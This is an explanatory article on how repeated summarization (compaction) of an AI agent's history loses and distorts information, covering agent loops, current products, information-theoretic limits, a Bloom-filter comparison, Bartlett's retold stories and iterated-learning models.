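# How repeated summarization distorts the memory of AI agents

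## How an agent's memory comes to be summarized again and again

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. A long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, so most agents replace their history with a summary, a step developers call compaction. If the task goes on, new history builds up after the summary until the agent has to compact again, and the text it compacts now includes the earlier summary. Most deployed agents remember the early part of a long job through this process, called iterated summarization.

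The agent then acts on whatever the summary contains. The model no longer receives details that the summary left out, and the agent treats a guess as a fact if the summary states it as one. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a guide for developers that the company has since archived, warns that a summary can lose details or give them the wrong weight, and that a bad fact in the summary can spoil later behavior. It also lists a benefit, which is that a fresh summary can leave earlier mistakes behind.

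### Why long work forces compaction

Language models read and write tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it accepts as input in one call. For every call, the agent has to rebuild this input from its instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of every action so far. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that storage is not what limits the agent. An agent can keep its whole unedited history (the raw record) on disk, and many do, but it can't show the model all of it in one call.

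Bigger windows postpone the problem. Several of Anthropic's Claude models now take a million tokens, and Anthropic says compaction works the same way at that size. But an agent can still fill a window quickly by reading. In He's *Context engineering* (2026), a tutorial that Anthropic published, a research agent has to compare eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each, or roughly 329,000 tokens in total, before it writes anything. Models also recall and reason less well as their input grows, an effect known as context rot, so developers often compact well before the window is full.

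### The loop, step by step

Tirmazi and colleagues set out the loop that most popular agents share. In outline:

1. The agent starts with a system prompt (standing instructions, usually from the developer) and a list of tools the model may use. It adds the user's message.
2. It sends all of this to the model, which returns text and often a request to run a tool.
3. The agent runs the tool, appends the reply and the result to its history, and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request. One user message can set off dozens of calls.
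4. When the history crosses a size threshold, the agent sends it to a summarizer, the model that writes the shorter version.
5. The summary takes the place of the history, and the agent carries on from there.
6. New replies and results pile up until the history crosses the threshold again. The summarizer now receives the old summary plus everything since.

The model that does the agent's work often writes the summaries too. But Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes a coding agent, Pi, that sends the summary request as a separate call, which can go to a different model.

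A little notation makes the consequence plain. Call the first stretch of history H₁, the stretch after the first compaction H₂, and so on, and write C for the summarizer. Then

S₁ = C(H₁), S₂ = C(S₁ + H₂), and in general Sₙ = C(Sₙ₋₁ + Hₙ).

One pass of C is a round. After n rounds, whatever remains of H₁ has gone through the summarizer n times, and Hₙ only once. The summarizer therefore rewrites the oldest material most often, and on many tasks that material contains the user's explanation of what they wanted.

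*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), another Anthropic tutorial, prints two successive summaries from a real run in which an agent worked through five customer-support tickets. The compaction threshold was deliberately low, at 5,000 tokens. The first summary, written after two tickets, gave the first customer's full tracking number, recorded that the second customer had received a Yellow Widget Lite instead of a Green Device Max, and quoted the second ticket's misleading subject line. The second summary described the first ticket as a tracking number reported invalid and the second as a wrong item received, omitting the number and the product names. It still recorded that the second ticket's subject and description didn't match, but no longer quoted the subject line.

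Losing the product names did no harm in this case. The agent finished all five tickets and used about a third fewer tokens than in a run without compaction. The order number survived, so someone could have looked the products up. This one short run illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it causes trouble. The second summary no longer contained the product names, so a third round could not have restored them from it.

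### Why agents don't summarize afresh from the raw record

An agent with the raw record on disk could write a new summary from the original each time, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues consider a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history, in which the agent writes a new 100,000-token summary for every query. They assume it uses Claude Fable 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Reading the history costs $8 and writing the summary costs $5, so each query costs $13 before the agent starts to answer it. At about 65 tokens per second, writing the summary takes about 26 minutes, and reading the input adds to that. Caching (reusing the provider's earlier processing of the same text) can reduce the $8, but not the $5 or the time spent writing. Both the cost and the delay grow as the history gets longer.

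An agent could do this work far less often by returning to the raw record only when its context window fills. But OpenAI requires that anything a developer sends to its separate compaction endpoint fit within the model's context window, and on a long enough job the raw record no longer does. The agent would then have to summarize the record in pieces and, once those summaries together grew too long, summarize them too. So carrying the last summary forward takes less work at first, and later the alternatives become somewhat similar because they also involve summarizing summaries.

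### How current products compact

Tirmazi and colleagues examined the code of Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent (version 0.125.0). When a session crosses a token threshold, set for each model somewhat below its context window, Codex sends the entire conversation to the model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary. The summary replaces the conversation, a step called compaction. Codex then shows a warning that accuracy can drop when a thread runs long or has gone through several compactions. Gemini CLI, Cursor, OpenCode and Goose differ in the details, but all of them build each later compaction on the previous summary.

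Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts automatically as it nears the limit, and a user can also trigger compaction by hand and say what to focus on. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the system prompt stays as it was, and the project's main instruction file and Claude's saved notes reload from disk, but the conversation becomes a structured summary. It covers the user's requests, key technical concepts, files and important code, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. Full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning are lost. To make up for some of this loss, Claude Code now re-reads up to five of the session's most recently modified files right after compacting. A file over 5,000 tokens comes back only as a path.

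Developers who build their own agents can leave the summarizing to the model provider. On OpenAI's service, compaction runs when the input passes a threshold that the developer sets, and it returns an encrypted item that OpenAI says is not meant for people to interpret. Developers may then drop everything that came before the latest such item. Because the summary is unreadable, researchers can find out what it lost only by questioning the model that continues from it.

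Anthropic's service returns a readable summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can request the summary themselves or have the service write it at a set threshold, and either way they can keep the most recent turns word for word. An earlier version of the service, described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, summarized at 150,000 tokens by default. The standard instructions were to include anything that would help the work continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The tutorial by He explains that the summarizer works on the whole transcript, and earlier summaries go into the new one along with everything else.

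Not every tool rewrites its old summaries. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, has a method that summarizes only what came after the last summary, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*, so the older text should not be rewritten a second time. Inspect also keeps the full message history, so compaction changes only the model's input.

### Three places where rewriting happens

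Compaction within a session is the most visible of the three cases. The other two involve a memory store, which is text that an agent saves outside the context window and reads in later sessions. All three can affect an agent's self-description, the stored text in which it states its own traits, values, limits, goals or history.

Within a session, an agent's descriptions of itself enter the summary through its account of the work. Claude Code's summary format has a place for errors and their fixes, and Anthropic's earlier default prompt calls for "learnings". Neither tells the model to describe itself, but an account of what went wrong is often an account of what the agent did wrong. Later compaction can distort these self-descriptions. A developer's description of the agent in the system prompt is safer, at least in Claude Code, because compaction leaves that text alone.

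The second place where summarizing happens is in notes carried between sessions. Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, but some information carries over through auto memory, Anthropic's name for notes that Claude writes itself based on the user's corrections and preferences. These notes include mistakes to avoid, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes load at the start of every session. A note about a mistake is therefore already a shortened account of an episode, written by the model that made the mistake, and it loads each time without the full episode. Compaction can also lead a model to write such notes. Inspect, for example, can warn a model that compaction is near so that it saves important information to files first.

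The third place is consolidation, in which a model rewrites several stored memories into a shorter or more general statement. The memory tool in He's tutorial lets a model replace text in its files and delete them, so it can consolidate its notes whenever it tidies them. Some products may do this in the background. The developer blog moelabs lists a "dreaming" process among Claude Code's memory layers, but that is an outsider's description and weak evidence of what the process does. Of the three, consolidation is the most likely to turn a record of what an agent did into a description of its character. For example, a model could easily replace notes about five separate mistakes with one sentence saying that the agent is careless.

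### An invented example

The following case is invented. A coding agent is working in a repository where each line of work has its own branch, a separate copy of the code that people can change without affecting the rest. The user gives an instruction that could mean two things. The agent picks one reading and deletes a branch, and the user, who meant the other, restores it. The agent's memory of this then goes through two rounds of rewriting:

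- Original note: "I once deleted a branch after an ambiguous instruction. The user restored it."
- After one round: "I sometimes delete things by mistake."
- After two rounds: "I am careless."

Four different changes happen here, and a summarizer can make any one of them without the others.

Omission is the simplest distortion. The second version leaves out the ambiguous instruction and the restoration, so a reader can't tell that the damage was temporary.

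Loss of qualification is the removal of words that limit a claim. In the first version, the word "once" specifies how often the thing happened. It becomes "sometimes" in the second version, and the third has no limit.

Generalization widens what the claim covers. "A branch" becomes "things", and then a statement about deleting becomes a statement about everything the agent does. The grammar also changes, so that the claim describes a lasting trait instead of a past event.

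Summarizing can change the emphasis of a story. The original note puts part of the blame on the instruction and says the outcome was fine. The phrase "by mistake" puts the blame on the agent alone, and the last version keeps only the agent's fault.

A busy reader might accept each shortening on its own. Yet nobody could infer from "I am careless" that there was a branch, an instruction or a user who fixed the problem in a moment. This example happens to end in a harsh judgment, but a summarizer could equally have ended with "I handle branch cleanup", which loses just as much detail and flatters the agent.

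## The view that repeated summarization must lose information

One view is that even a skilled summarizer must lose information, because a summary is far shorter than the history it replaces. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summaries use 90 to 99% fewer tokens. On this view, a more capable model might choose better what to drop, but it would still drop something the agent later needs.

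The mathematics behind this view is sound. What is open to dispute is how much of the damage to real agents' memories it explains.

### Two histories, one summary

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give the argument in its simplest form. Suppose two different histories, H and H′, lead to the same summary:

C(H) = C(H′), where H ≠ H′.

If two histories, H and H′, produce the same summary, an agent that has only the summary can't tell them apart. When a later question has different answers under H and H′, the agent can't reliably get both right. Suppose the user wanted a release deployed to the test server in H and to the live server in H′. If both summaries read "The user wants the release deployed", no later model can work out which server the user meant, however capable it is. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that can still search the raw record, because it doesn't have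 to answer from the summary alone.

A summary of 1,000 bits can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different values and a history of 10,000 bits can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so different histories must often share a summary. This is harmless when the histories differ only in details that nobody will ask about, such as the wording of an error message, and a good summarizer merges exactly those histories. Information that matters is lost when histories differ in more ways that matter than the summary has room to record.

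### Why another round can't bring a detail back

In Anthropic's customer-support run, the first summary gave a tracking number, X, and the second left it out. The mutual information between X and a summary S, written I(X; S), is the number of bits by which reading S reduces a reader's uncertainty about X. It is zero if S reveals nothing about X, and it equals the reader's entire initial uncertainty if S determines X.

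If the summarizer writes each summary from the previous one alone, the summaries form a chain, X → S₁ → S₂ → S₃, and

I(X; S₃) ≤ I(X; S₂) ≤ I(X; S₁).

By the data-processing inequality, an estimate of a quantity can't contain more information about that quantity than the data it was made from (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019, *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*). A later summarizer may write more clearly than an earlier one, and it may guess a number that the earlier summary left out, but it can base the guess only on that summary and on information the model already had.

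The inequality uses ≤ rather than <, so a round can lose nothing, for example by copying the tracking number across. It also assumes that each summary depends only on the previous one, which is often untrue in a working agent because new history goes into each summary too. If the agent looks the order up again between rounds, the number is available again. The inequality rules out only recovering lost information from the summary alone.

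### How much error a small memory forces

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) expresses the argument as a minimum error rate. It treats compaction as a rate-distortion problem, a standard problem in information theory that trades the size of a stored copy (the rate) against the harm done by its imperfections (the distortion). A summarizer turns the history into a memory of at most B bits. The model must later use that memory to answer a question Q, whose right answer is Y. The best summarizer minimizes the expected error within the size limit.

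However good it is, they show, its error rate obeys

P_e ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂|Y|

whenever B is smaller than the number of bits that the history has to supply to answer the question. The symbols are:

- P_e is the probability that the model answers wrongly.
- H(Y|Q) is the entropy of the answer given the question, which is how uncertain someone is, in bits, after seeing the question but not the history. (H followed by a bracket is the usual sign for entropy and has nothing to do with the history H.)
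- B is the size of the memory in bits.
- |Y| is the number of possible answers.

The derivation takes two steps. The model computes its answer from the memory and the question, so by the data-processing inequality the answer can carry at most B bits of information from the history. Fano's inequality, which is the source of the "− 1", then converts the missing bits into a probability of error. Scarlett and Cevher give the intuition that errors can be rare only if the available information is close to the initial uncertainty.

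A question with 1,024 equally likely answers takes 10 bits to answer, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If the memory carries 4 of those bits, the bound gives (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 0.5, so the model must be wrong at least half the time.

The actual error rate can be much higher than this bound. A memory with room for exactly 4 bits has only 16 possible states, so it can lead the model to at most 16 of the 1,024 answers, and the model will be wrong at least 98% of the time. The bound is lower because it also covers memories that carry 4 bits on average, such as one that holds the full answer in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest.

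The space a memory needs therefore depends on the questions it has to answer. Recording whether the tests passed takes one bit. The 40-character code that identifies a version of a project in Git, a common tool for tracking code changes, takes 160 bits, and a summary that gets one digit wrong is useless for identifying that version. This is why Colaco and Lahjouji expect compression to do serious harm to exact retrieval but have little effect on answers to questions about the gist.

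### Summarizing before anyone has asked

An agent usually compacts its history before it is clear which details later tasks will need. The summary therefore has to divide its limited space among everything that might come up, whereas a summary written for a known question could contain only the answer.

Colaco and Lahjouji's estimate of how much a summarizer loses by not knowing the question in advance is far too low as a general rule. They put the loss at H(Q), the entropy of the question, so that a memory of B bits is worth roughly B − H(Q). With 1,024 equally likely questions, that would be a loss of only 10 bits. Suppose the history is a string of 1,024 random bits and someone will later ask for one of them. A summarizer that knows which one needs to store only that bit. By the formula, a summarizer that doesn't know should need about 11. But a summary that always supports the right answer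 needs all 1,024, because with fewer, two different strings would share a summary. Asked about a position where the strings differ, that summary would give the same answer for both, and one answer would be wrong.

Even if some errors are allowed, the summary must still grow in proportion to the length of the string. This is a standard result about the problem, which computer scientists call INDEX, and *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026), a paper on algorithms with limited memory, relies on it. So when the question isn't known in advance, the summary may have to be about as large as the history itself. This makes a stronger case for unavoidable loss than Colaco and Lahjouji's own formula does.

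*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) computes the lowest error that any compressor can reach at each length, using artificial prompts of zeros and ones that are simple enough to make this possible. The lowest possible error was clearly lower when the compressor knew the question the prompt would be used to answer. Of the methods tested, only one of the paper's own, which uses the question and varies how much it keeps, beat the best possible compressor that doesn't know the question. Most existing methods fell far short of the limits, so a good part of their error came from the methods and not from lack of space.

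Real agents usually know more about what information they will need later than the summarizer in the INDEX example does. An agent halfway through fixing a bug, for instance, can expect to need facts about the bug.

### Compaction as a one-way message

Computer science has a theory for this situation. In the simplest setting in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015), Alice holds some data and Bob holds a question about it. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing the question, and Bob has to answer from that message alone. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate at or below a chosen level.

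Tirmazi and colleagues prove that compaction by summary is the same problem as one-way communication. A compaction scheme uses one function to turn the history into a summary of at most B bits, and a second to return an answer given the summary and a question. In an agent, the summarizer computes the first function and the model's later calls compute the second. In a one-way protocol, Alice computes the first and Bob computes the second. Every compaction scheme is therefore a protocol with the same message length and the same error on every input, and every protocol is a compaction scheme. If a scheme makes random choices, the argument applies to each possible set of choices, and averaging over them gives the general result. For a given error rate, the shortest possible summary is exactly as long as Alice's shortest possible message.

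The proof is close to a relabeling, but it is useful because decades of results about Alice and Bob now apply to agents. A minimum summary length holds for every summarizer, every model that reads the summary, and every notation. Covering every notation matters because rewriting can save a lot of space over deleting. In one example, a summary has to record which of 1,024 known items are present. A free-form summary can do this in 1,024 bits, one for each item, whereas a scheme that can only keep or drop the items themselves needs 10,240. The theorem doesn't show that a language model can reach a given length just because some scheme could, and it doesn't cover someone who reads the summary first and then picks a question to defeat it.

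Tirmazi and colleagues give the practical example of an agent that scans a code repository and notes which outside packages it uses. The user later supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. Since that list could name any package, a summary that always leads to the right answer must specify exactly which packages the project uses, which takes essentially as much space as storing them outright. They warn that this may be infeasible for large repositories. An ordinary project needs little space, though, since picking out 200 packages from a million takes about 2,800 bits, or 350 bytes.

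### A test of a deployed compaction service

Tirmazi and colleagues also compared a real product with the theoretical limit. They drew 15,000 web addresses at random from a public dataset, placed them in the context of Claude Opus 4.8 (about 500,000 tokens) and had Anthropic's compaction service summarize the conversation. They explained in the prompt that every later question would be whether a given address was on the list, and asked for the representation that would lead to the fewest mistakes. They put 200 such questions to the model, each in a separate request with only the summary as context. Half the questions were about addresses on the list and half were about other addresses from the same dataset. They repeated this with three different samples.

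The comparison was with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is on a list. It starts as a row of bits, all zero. To record an item, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To check an item, the program looks up its positions. If any of them holds a zero, the item is certainly not on the list. If all hold ones, it probably is, though other items may have set those bits. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a listed item but sometimes accepts an unlisted one, more often when it has fewer bits per item.

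| Memory | Size (kilobits) | Unlisted addresses accepted | Listed addresses rejected | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, run 1 | 14.3 | 4% | 97% | 50.5% |
| Summary, run 2 | 13.6 | 28% | 79% | 53.5% |
| Summary, run 3 | 14.8 | 48% | 63% | 55.5% |
| Bloom filter, calculated | about 14 | 64% | 0% | 32% |
| Full list, no compaction | 7,280 | 0% | 4% | 2% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the summaries didn't help. In the control experiment (last row), the same model had the full list in its context and made almost no mistakes, so the errors came from compaction, not from difficulty with the questions.

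Lack of space accounts for roughly half the error that Tirmazi and colleagues observed. The summaries had less than one bit per address. By the formula the researchers use, even a perfect filter of that size, one that never misses a listed address, would be wrong about 26% of the time. The rest of the error came from how the model used the space. It described the general character of the list, with its phishing pages, genealogy sites and hockey, which can't separate a listed address from an unlisted one in the same dataset.

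The experimenters also did not impose the 14 kilobits; they measured whatever the service returned. A Bloom filter that wrongly accepts only 1% of unlisted addresses would need about 144 kilobits here, a fiftieth of the size of the list, and would fit easily in the context window. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that it is unknown whether a language model could read such a filter, and they stress that they tested one product on one kind of question. The result is good evidence that compaction can destroy information completely, but weaker evidence that the loss was unavoidable.

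### Real histories repeat themselves

Tirmazi and colleagues regard their list as a favorable case, because web addresses share domains and patterns that a summarizer can exploit. But they chose the addresses at random, and every question was about which ones were on the list. Most working sessions contain more redundancy than this. For example, the same error message turns up five times, a later decision implies an earlier one, and most of the code that an agent has read is still on disk.

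Colaco and Lahjouji concede that worst-case theory doesn't predict what engineers routinely achieve, such as shortening prompts about twentyfold and cutting the cache a model keeps of text it has already processed by 80 to 93%. Their explanation is that on realistic data the answers depend on far fewer bits of the history than in the worst case. That is plausible, but nobody can yet estimate that number before compacting, so a developer can't use the theory to tell whether a particular session will fit into a particular summary. This also makes the explanation hard to refute, because one can always blame a failure on too little space afterwards.

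Some evidence does fit the explanation. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on long programming and research tasks and found that GPT-5.4 scored no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions, although an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, declined. They argue that scores hold up because the agent's progress is saved in files it can reread. Each rereading brings in information from outside the chain of summaries, so the data-processing inequality no longer applies to the agent's record of its progress. The agent can't recover a rule this way if the user stated it only once, in the conversation.

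### What repetition adds

The theorem of Tirmazi and colleagues covers a single compaction. They call this the most favorable case for the agent, since later rounds can only discard more, and they leave open how error grows over many rounds. The theorem's lower limits still apply to repeated compaction. Roughgarden describes streaming algorithms, which read data once, item by item, keeping only a small memory that they update. If Alice runs such an algorithm on the first part of the data and hands its memory to Bob, that memory is her message, so the limits hold however many times the algorithm has updated it.

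But in the same field, thousands of updates sometimes do no harm. If one item makes up more than half of a long stream, an algorithm can find it by storing only one candidate and one counter. It adds one to the counter when the next item matches the candidate and subtracts one when it doesn't. If the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the new candidate. The algorithm keeps overwriting its memory but still ends with the right answer, because its designer knew the question in advance and chose to store what was needed to answer it. If such an item isn't guaranteed to exist, no algorithm with a small memory can check in one pass whether it does.

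So the loss is forced by growth, not rewriting. If every stretch of work adds K bits that matter and the summary can hold B bits, then after n stretches there are nK bits to keep, and some must be lost once nK exceeds B. The same is true if the agent writes a single summary of that length from the raw record, so limited space gives no reason to expect ten rounds to do worse than one. Colaco and Lahjouji expect error to grow faster than the number of rounds, and report a small experiment on repeated compaction, but their bound has no term for the number of rounds.

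Without a theory, a simple calculation can illustrate how the losses compound. If each round of summarization keeps each surviving fact with probability 0.9, the loss looks tolerable in any one summary, but only about 35% of the oldest facts are left after ten rounds (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

The constant rate is an assumption, however, and probably wrong, because some facts survive summarization better than others. If half of them have a 99% chance of surviving each round and the other half 81%, the average in the first round is still 90%, but 51% are left after ten rounds, because most of the fragile facts are lost early and the durable ones remain. A fixed summary length tends to speed up the loss of older facts, since newer ones must fit in the same space.

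The rate of loss wasn't constant in Salle and colleagues' measurements either. One of their programming tasks came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The first summary therefore kept 69% of the rules. If each later round had kept 69% of the remaining rules, fewer than 3% would have been left after ten rounds, but 36% were. These averages mix several models, and only the longest runs reached a thirtieth summary, so they don't show how any single agent lost the rules over time.

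### Which way the errors lean

An error rate does not show which kinds of errors a model makes, and summaries that lose about the same amount of information can lead to very different behavior. In the test of Anthropic's service, none of the three summaries helped the model tell listed addresses from unlisted ones. With the first summary, the model answered no for nearly every address. With the third, it answered yes for 48% of the unlisted addresses and 37% of the listed ones.

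Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, similarly object that earlier theories blame errors on compression without explaining what form the errors take. They study a memory that has to tell a limited number of true facts from a vast number of plausible falsehoods, where the facts follow no pattern, as with phone numbers. They prove that, under a standard measure of error, a memory with too little space does best by accepting every true fact with high confidence and some of the falsehoods with the same confidence. Forgetting facts or expressing general doubt would be a worse use of the same space. They found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones tuned on the ID numbers of real books.

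That is a prediction about the kind of mistake to expect, but it concerns what a model stores in its weights during training and extends to written summaries only by analogy. In the first run with Claude Opus 4.8, the model did the opposite and rejected 97% of the listed addresses. The theorem also doesn't predict which falsehoods a memory will accept. That is a large gap for an agent's notes about itself, because "I am careless" and "I am careful" take up practically the same space, so a shortage of space can't explain why a summarizer would write one and not the other.

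## The view that repeated retelling pulls text toward a model's own tendencies

A second view is that the direction of a summary's errors comes from the summarizer's own habits. When a model rewrites a text, it chooses what a vague phrase meant, which details matter and what tone to take, and it tends to make these choices the same way each time. One rewrite may shift the text only slightly, but if later rewrites shift it in the same direction, the changes add up, and texts that started out different come to resemble each other. Researchers use the term "attractor" for the value or form that the texts move toward.

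### Bartlett's retold stories

The idea predates language models. In his 1932 book *Remembering*, the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which people read a story and later wrote it down from memory. In repeated reproduction, one person recalled the same story several times over weeks or months. In serial reproduction, each person after the first read only the previous person's version, then wrote a new one for the next person. Psychologists now call this second design a transmission chain, and it works like the children's game of telephone.

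Bartlett's best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. A young man joins a war party, hears that his companions are ghosts, is hit without feeling hurt, and dies at home the next sunrise as something black comes out of his mouth. Bartlett's English readers found much of this strange. As they passed the story along, it became shorter and more orderly, and its supernatural parts faded, leaving little more than a fight and a death.

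Bartlett's explanation was that people remember with the help of schemas, organized bodies of past experience that they use to interpret new material. Many of his readers seem to have taken the tale for an adventure story. They forgot what didn't fit and added connections missing from the original. *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a reissue of Bartlett's chapter on serial reproduction, describes stories and designs passing from person to person until they reach a "conventionalised form". That form differs between social groups, so one story can end up as several very different ones. Dallinger's *Bartlett (1932), stories*, a page from the documentation of a software package for running experiments, also stresses that the retold memories took on features of the teller's culture.

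Bergman and Roediger, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, note that nobody had replicated the growing errors Bartlett reported when one person recalled a story repeatedly. They followed his procedure closely, testing people after 15 minutes, after a week and, for as many as they could reach, after six months. People did recall less over time, and distortions made up more of what they recalled.

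The amount of drift also depends on the story. Over five retellings, people preserved a familiar urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker better than "The War of the Ghosts", as the schema account predicts for a story that already has a conventional form. They also recalled more when writing for a strict audience. Bartlett never claimed that accurate recall was impossible, and his own book contains impressive examples of it.

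When an agent rewrites its notes, the same model writes every version, as in repeated reproduction, but it keeps only the text from the previous round, as in serial reproduction. So the agent resembles a chain of people who all have the same schemas.

### Why a chain of learners can end at its prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) modeled this kind of chain mathematically in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They studied how languages change as each generation learns from the one before, a process called iterated learning. Each learner in their model sees some data d, such as a few sentences, picks a hypothesis h about the language that produced them, and uses h to produce data for the next learner.

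The learners follow Bayes' rule. Each has a prior, P(h), which says how probable each hypothesis is before any data arrive. The likelihood, P(d|h), says how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true. Together they give the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis once the learner has seen the data:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d).

Griffiths and Kalish prove that if each learner samples from the posterior, meaning it picks a hypothesis at random with these posterior probabilities, the chain converges to the prior. After enough learners, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis is the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever the first learner saw.

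The core of the proof is short. Suppose that at some point in the chain the learners' hypotheses already follow the prior. The data they produce then have the distribution P(d), and the next learner picks h with probability

Σ P(h|d) P(d) = Σ P(d|h) P(h) = P(h),

where both sums run over all possible data. The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. Standard results on Markov chains (processes in which each state depends only on the one before) then show that the chain gets there from any start, provided that learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other and don't alternate in a fixed rhythm. Intuitively, the original data enter the chain once, whereas the prior acts on it in every round.

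Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to mean everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard for a learner to adopt, including memory limits and experience from other areas. A prior doesn't have to be a conscious or inborn belief. For a language model, it would include the model's training and the standing instructions in its prompt.

### A note with two readings

To illustrate the theorem with numbers, suppose an agent's memory contains an instruction to clean up old branches. This could mean deleting only the old branches whose changes are already in the main code, or deleting every old branch. The model is biased toward the first reading, with a prior probability of 0.8 against 0.2 for the second. Each time the model rewrites the note, there is a 70% chance that the new wording points to the reading the model was using and a 30% chance that it points to the other.

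If the wording points to the likely reading, the next reader's posterior probability for that reading is

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90.

If it points to the unlikely reading, the posterior probability of the likely one is still

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

If the user meant the unlikely reading, the chain starts there, and the next reader adopts the likely reading with probability 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.63 ≈ 0.71. A reader who starts from the likely reading passes it on with probability 0.82, so the chance of the likely reading after two steps is 0.71 × 0.82 + 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 0.79. With more steps, it approaches 0.80.

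Clearer wording slows this down but doesn't change the eventual outcome. The table gives the probability that the chain has switched to the likely reading, calculated the same way for three levels of clarity.

| Wording points to the intended reading | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 95% of the time | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
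| 99% of the time | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

At 99%, a single rewrite looks almost perfectly safe, yet after ten rounds more than a third of such chains have switched to the wrong reading. A chain is sure to keep its original reading only at 100%, because then no wording can lead a reader from one reading to the other. Copying the user's sentence word for word also keeps the sentence from changing, although each reader may still misunderstand it.

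Even after the chains have converged to the prior, a fifth of them hold the unlikely reading at any given moment, including some that started with the likely one. Errors therefore occur in both directions, but they are far more common when the true reading is one to which the model assigns a low probability.

### When learners always pick the likeliest reading

The result changes if each learner adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling. In the example with 70% clarity, the likely reading has a posterior probability of 0.63 even when the wording points the other way, so every learner chooses it. Every chain therefore has the likely reading after one round and keeps it, which turns an 80% preference into a certainty.

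Griffiths and Kalish show that a weak preference can have a large effect on such learners. In one of their examples, learners choose between two languages that agree about only some objects. Suppose the languages agree about half of the objects, and speakers make an error 5% of the time. By their formula, the favored language ends up in use about 95% of the time, whether the learners' initial preference for it was 51% or 90%. This happens because a learner whose data fit both languages equally well always picks the favored one, however slight the preference.

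Maximizing exaggerates the prior only when the material is ambiguous, though. If the two languages never agree, the data are clear enough to override the prior in every round, so the same error rate leaves each language in use half the time. Language models can behave like either kind of learner, since developers can have them sample their words or always take the most probable one. Where a model's settings favor probable wording, a mild habit could therefore affect a summary more than the sampling theorem suggests.

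### What the theorem assumes

An agent's memory meets some of Griffiths and Kalish's assumptions better than human languages do. They assume that all learners have the same prior and produce data in the same way. This is roughly true if one model writes every summary with the same prompt, but not if the developer changes the model or the prompt partway. They also assume that each learner knows how probable each piece of data is under each hypothesis, so it interprets a text using the same probabilities its predecessor used to write it.

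Agents most often break the assumption that each learner receives data only from the previous learner, because new history also enters every summary. Later work on iterated learning found that when the structure of the world affects what learners talk about, their languages come to depend on the world as well as on the prior. Files that an agent rereads could anchor its notes in the same way.

People behave roughly as the theorem predicts. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which each participant learned a relation between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. The relation became a straight rising line within one to four generations, whatever it was at the start of the chain. The same paper cites work by Ferdinand and colleagues, who found similar dynamics in learners that don't use Bayes' rule. That matters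 for language models because nobody designed them to compute posteriors. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths apply the method to language models, running chains of prompts to find out a model's priors. They also warn that neural networks are still far from the idealized learners in the theorem.

### Language models play the telephone game

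Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran the experiment that comes closest to Bartlett's with language models. They used six models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They started from 20 texts by people, made up of ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments, which they chose to cover a wide range of tone, difficulty and length. Each chain had one of three tasks:

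- *Rephrase* the text without changing its meaning.
- *Take inspiration* from the text to write a new one.
- *Continue* the text.

The model received only the task and the previous output, and each chain ran for 50 steps. The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. They used automatic tools to measure each output's toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it is, from 0 to 1), positivity (from −1 to 1), reading difficulty and length.

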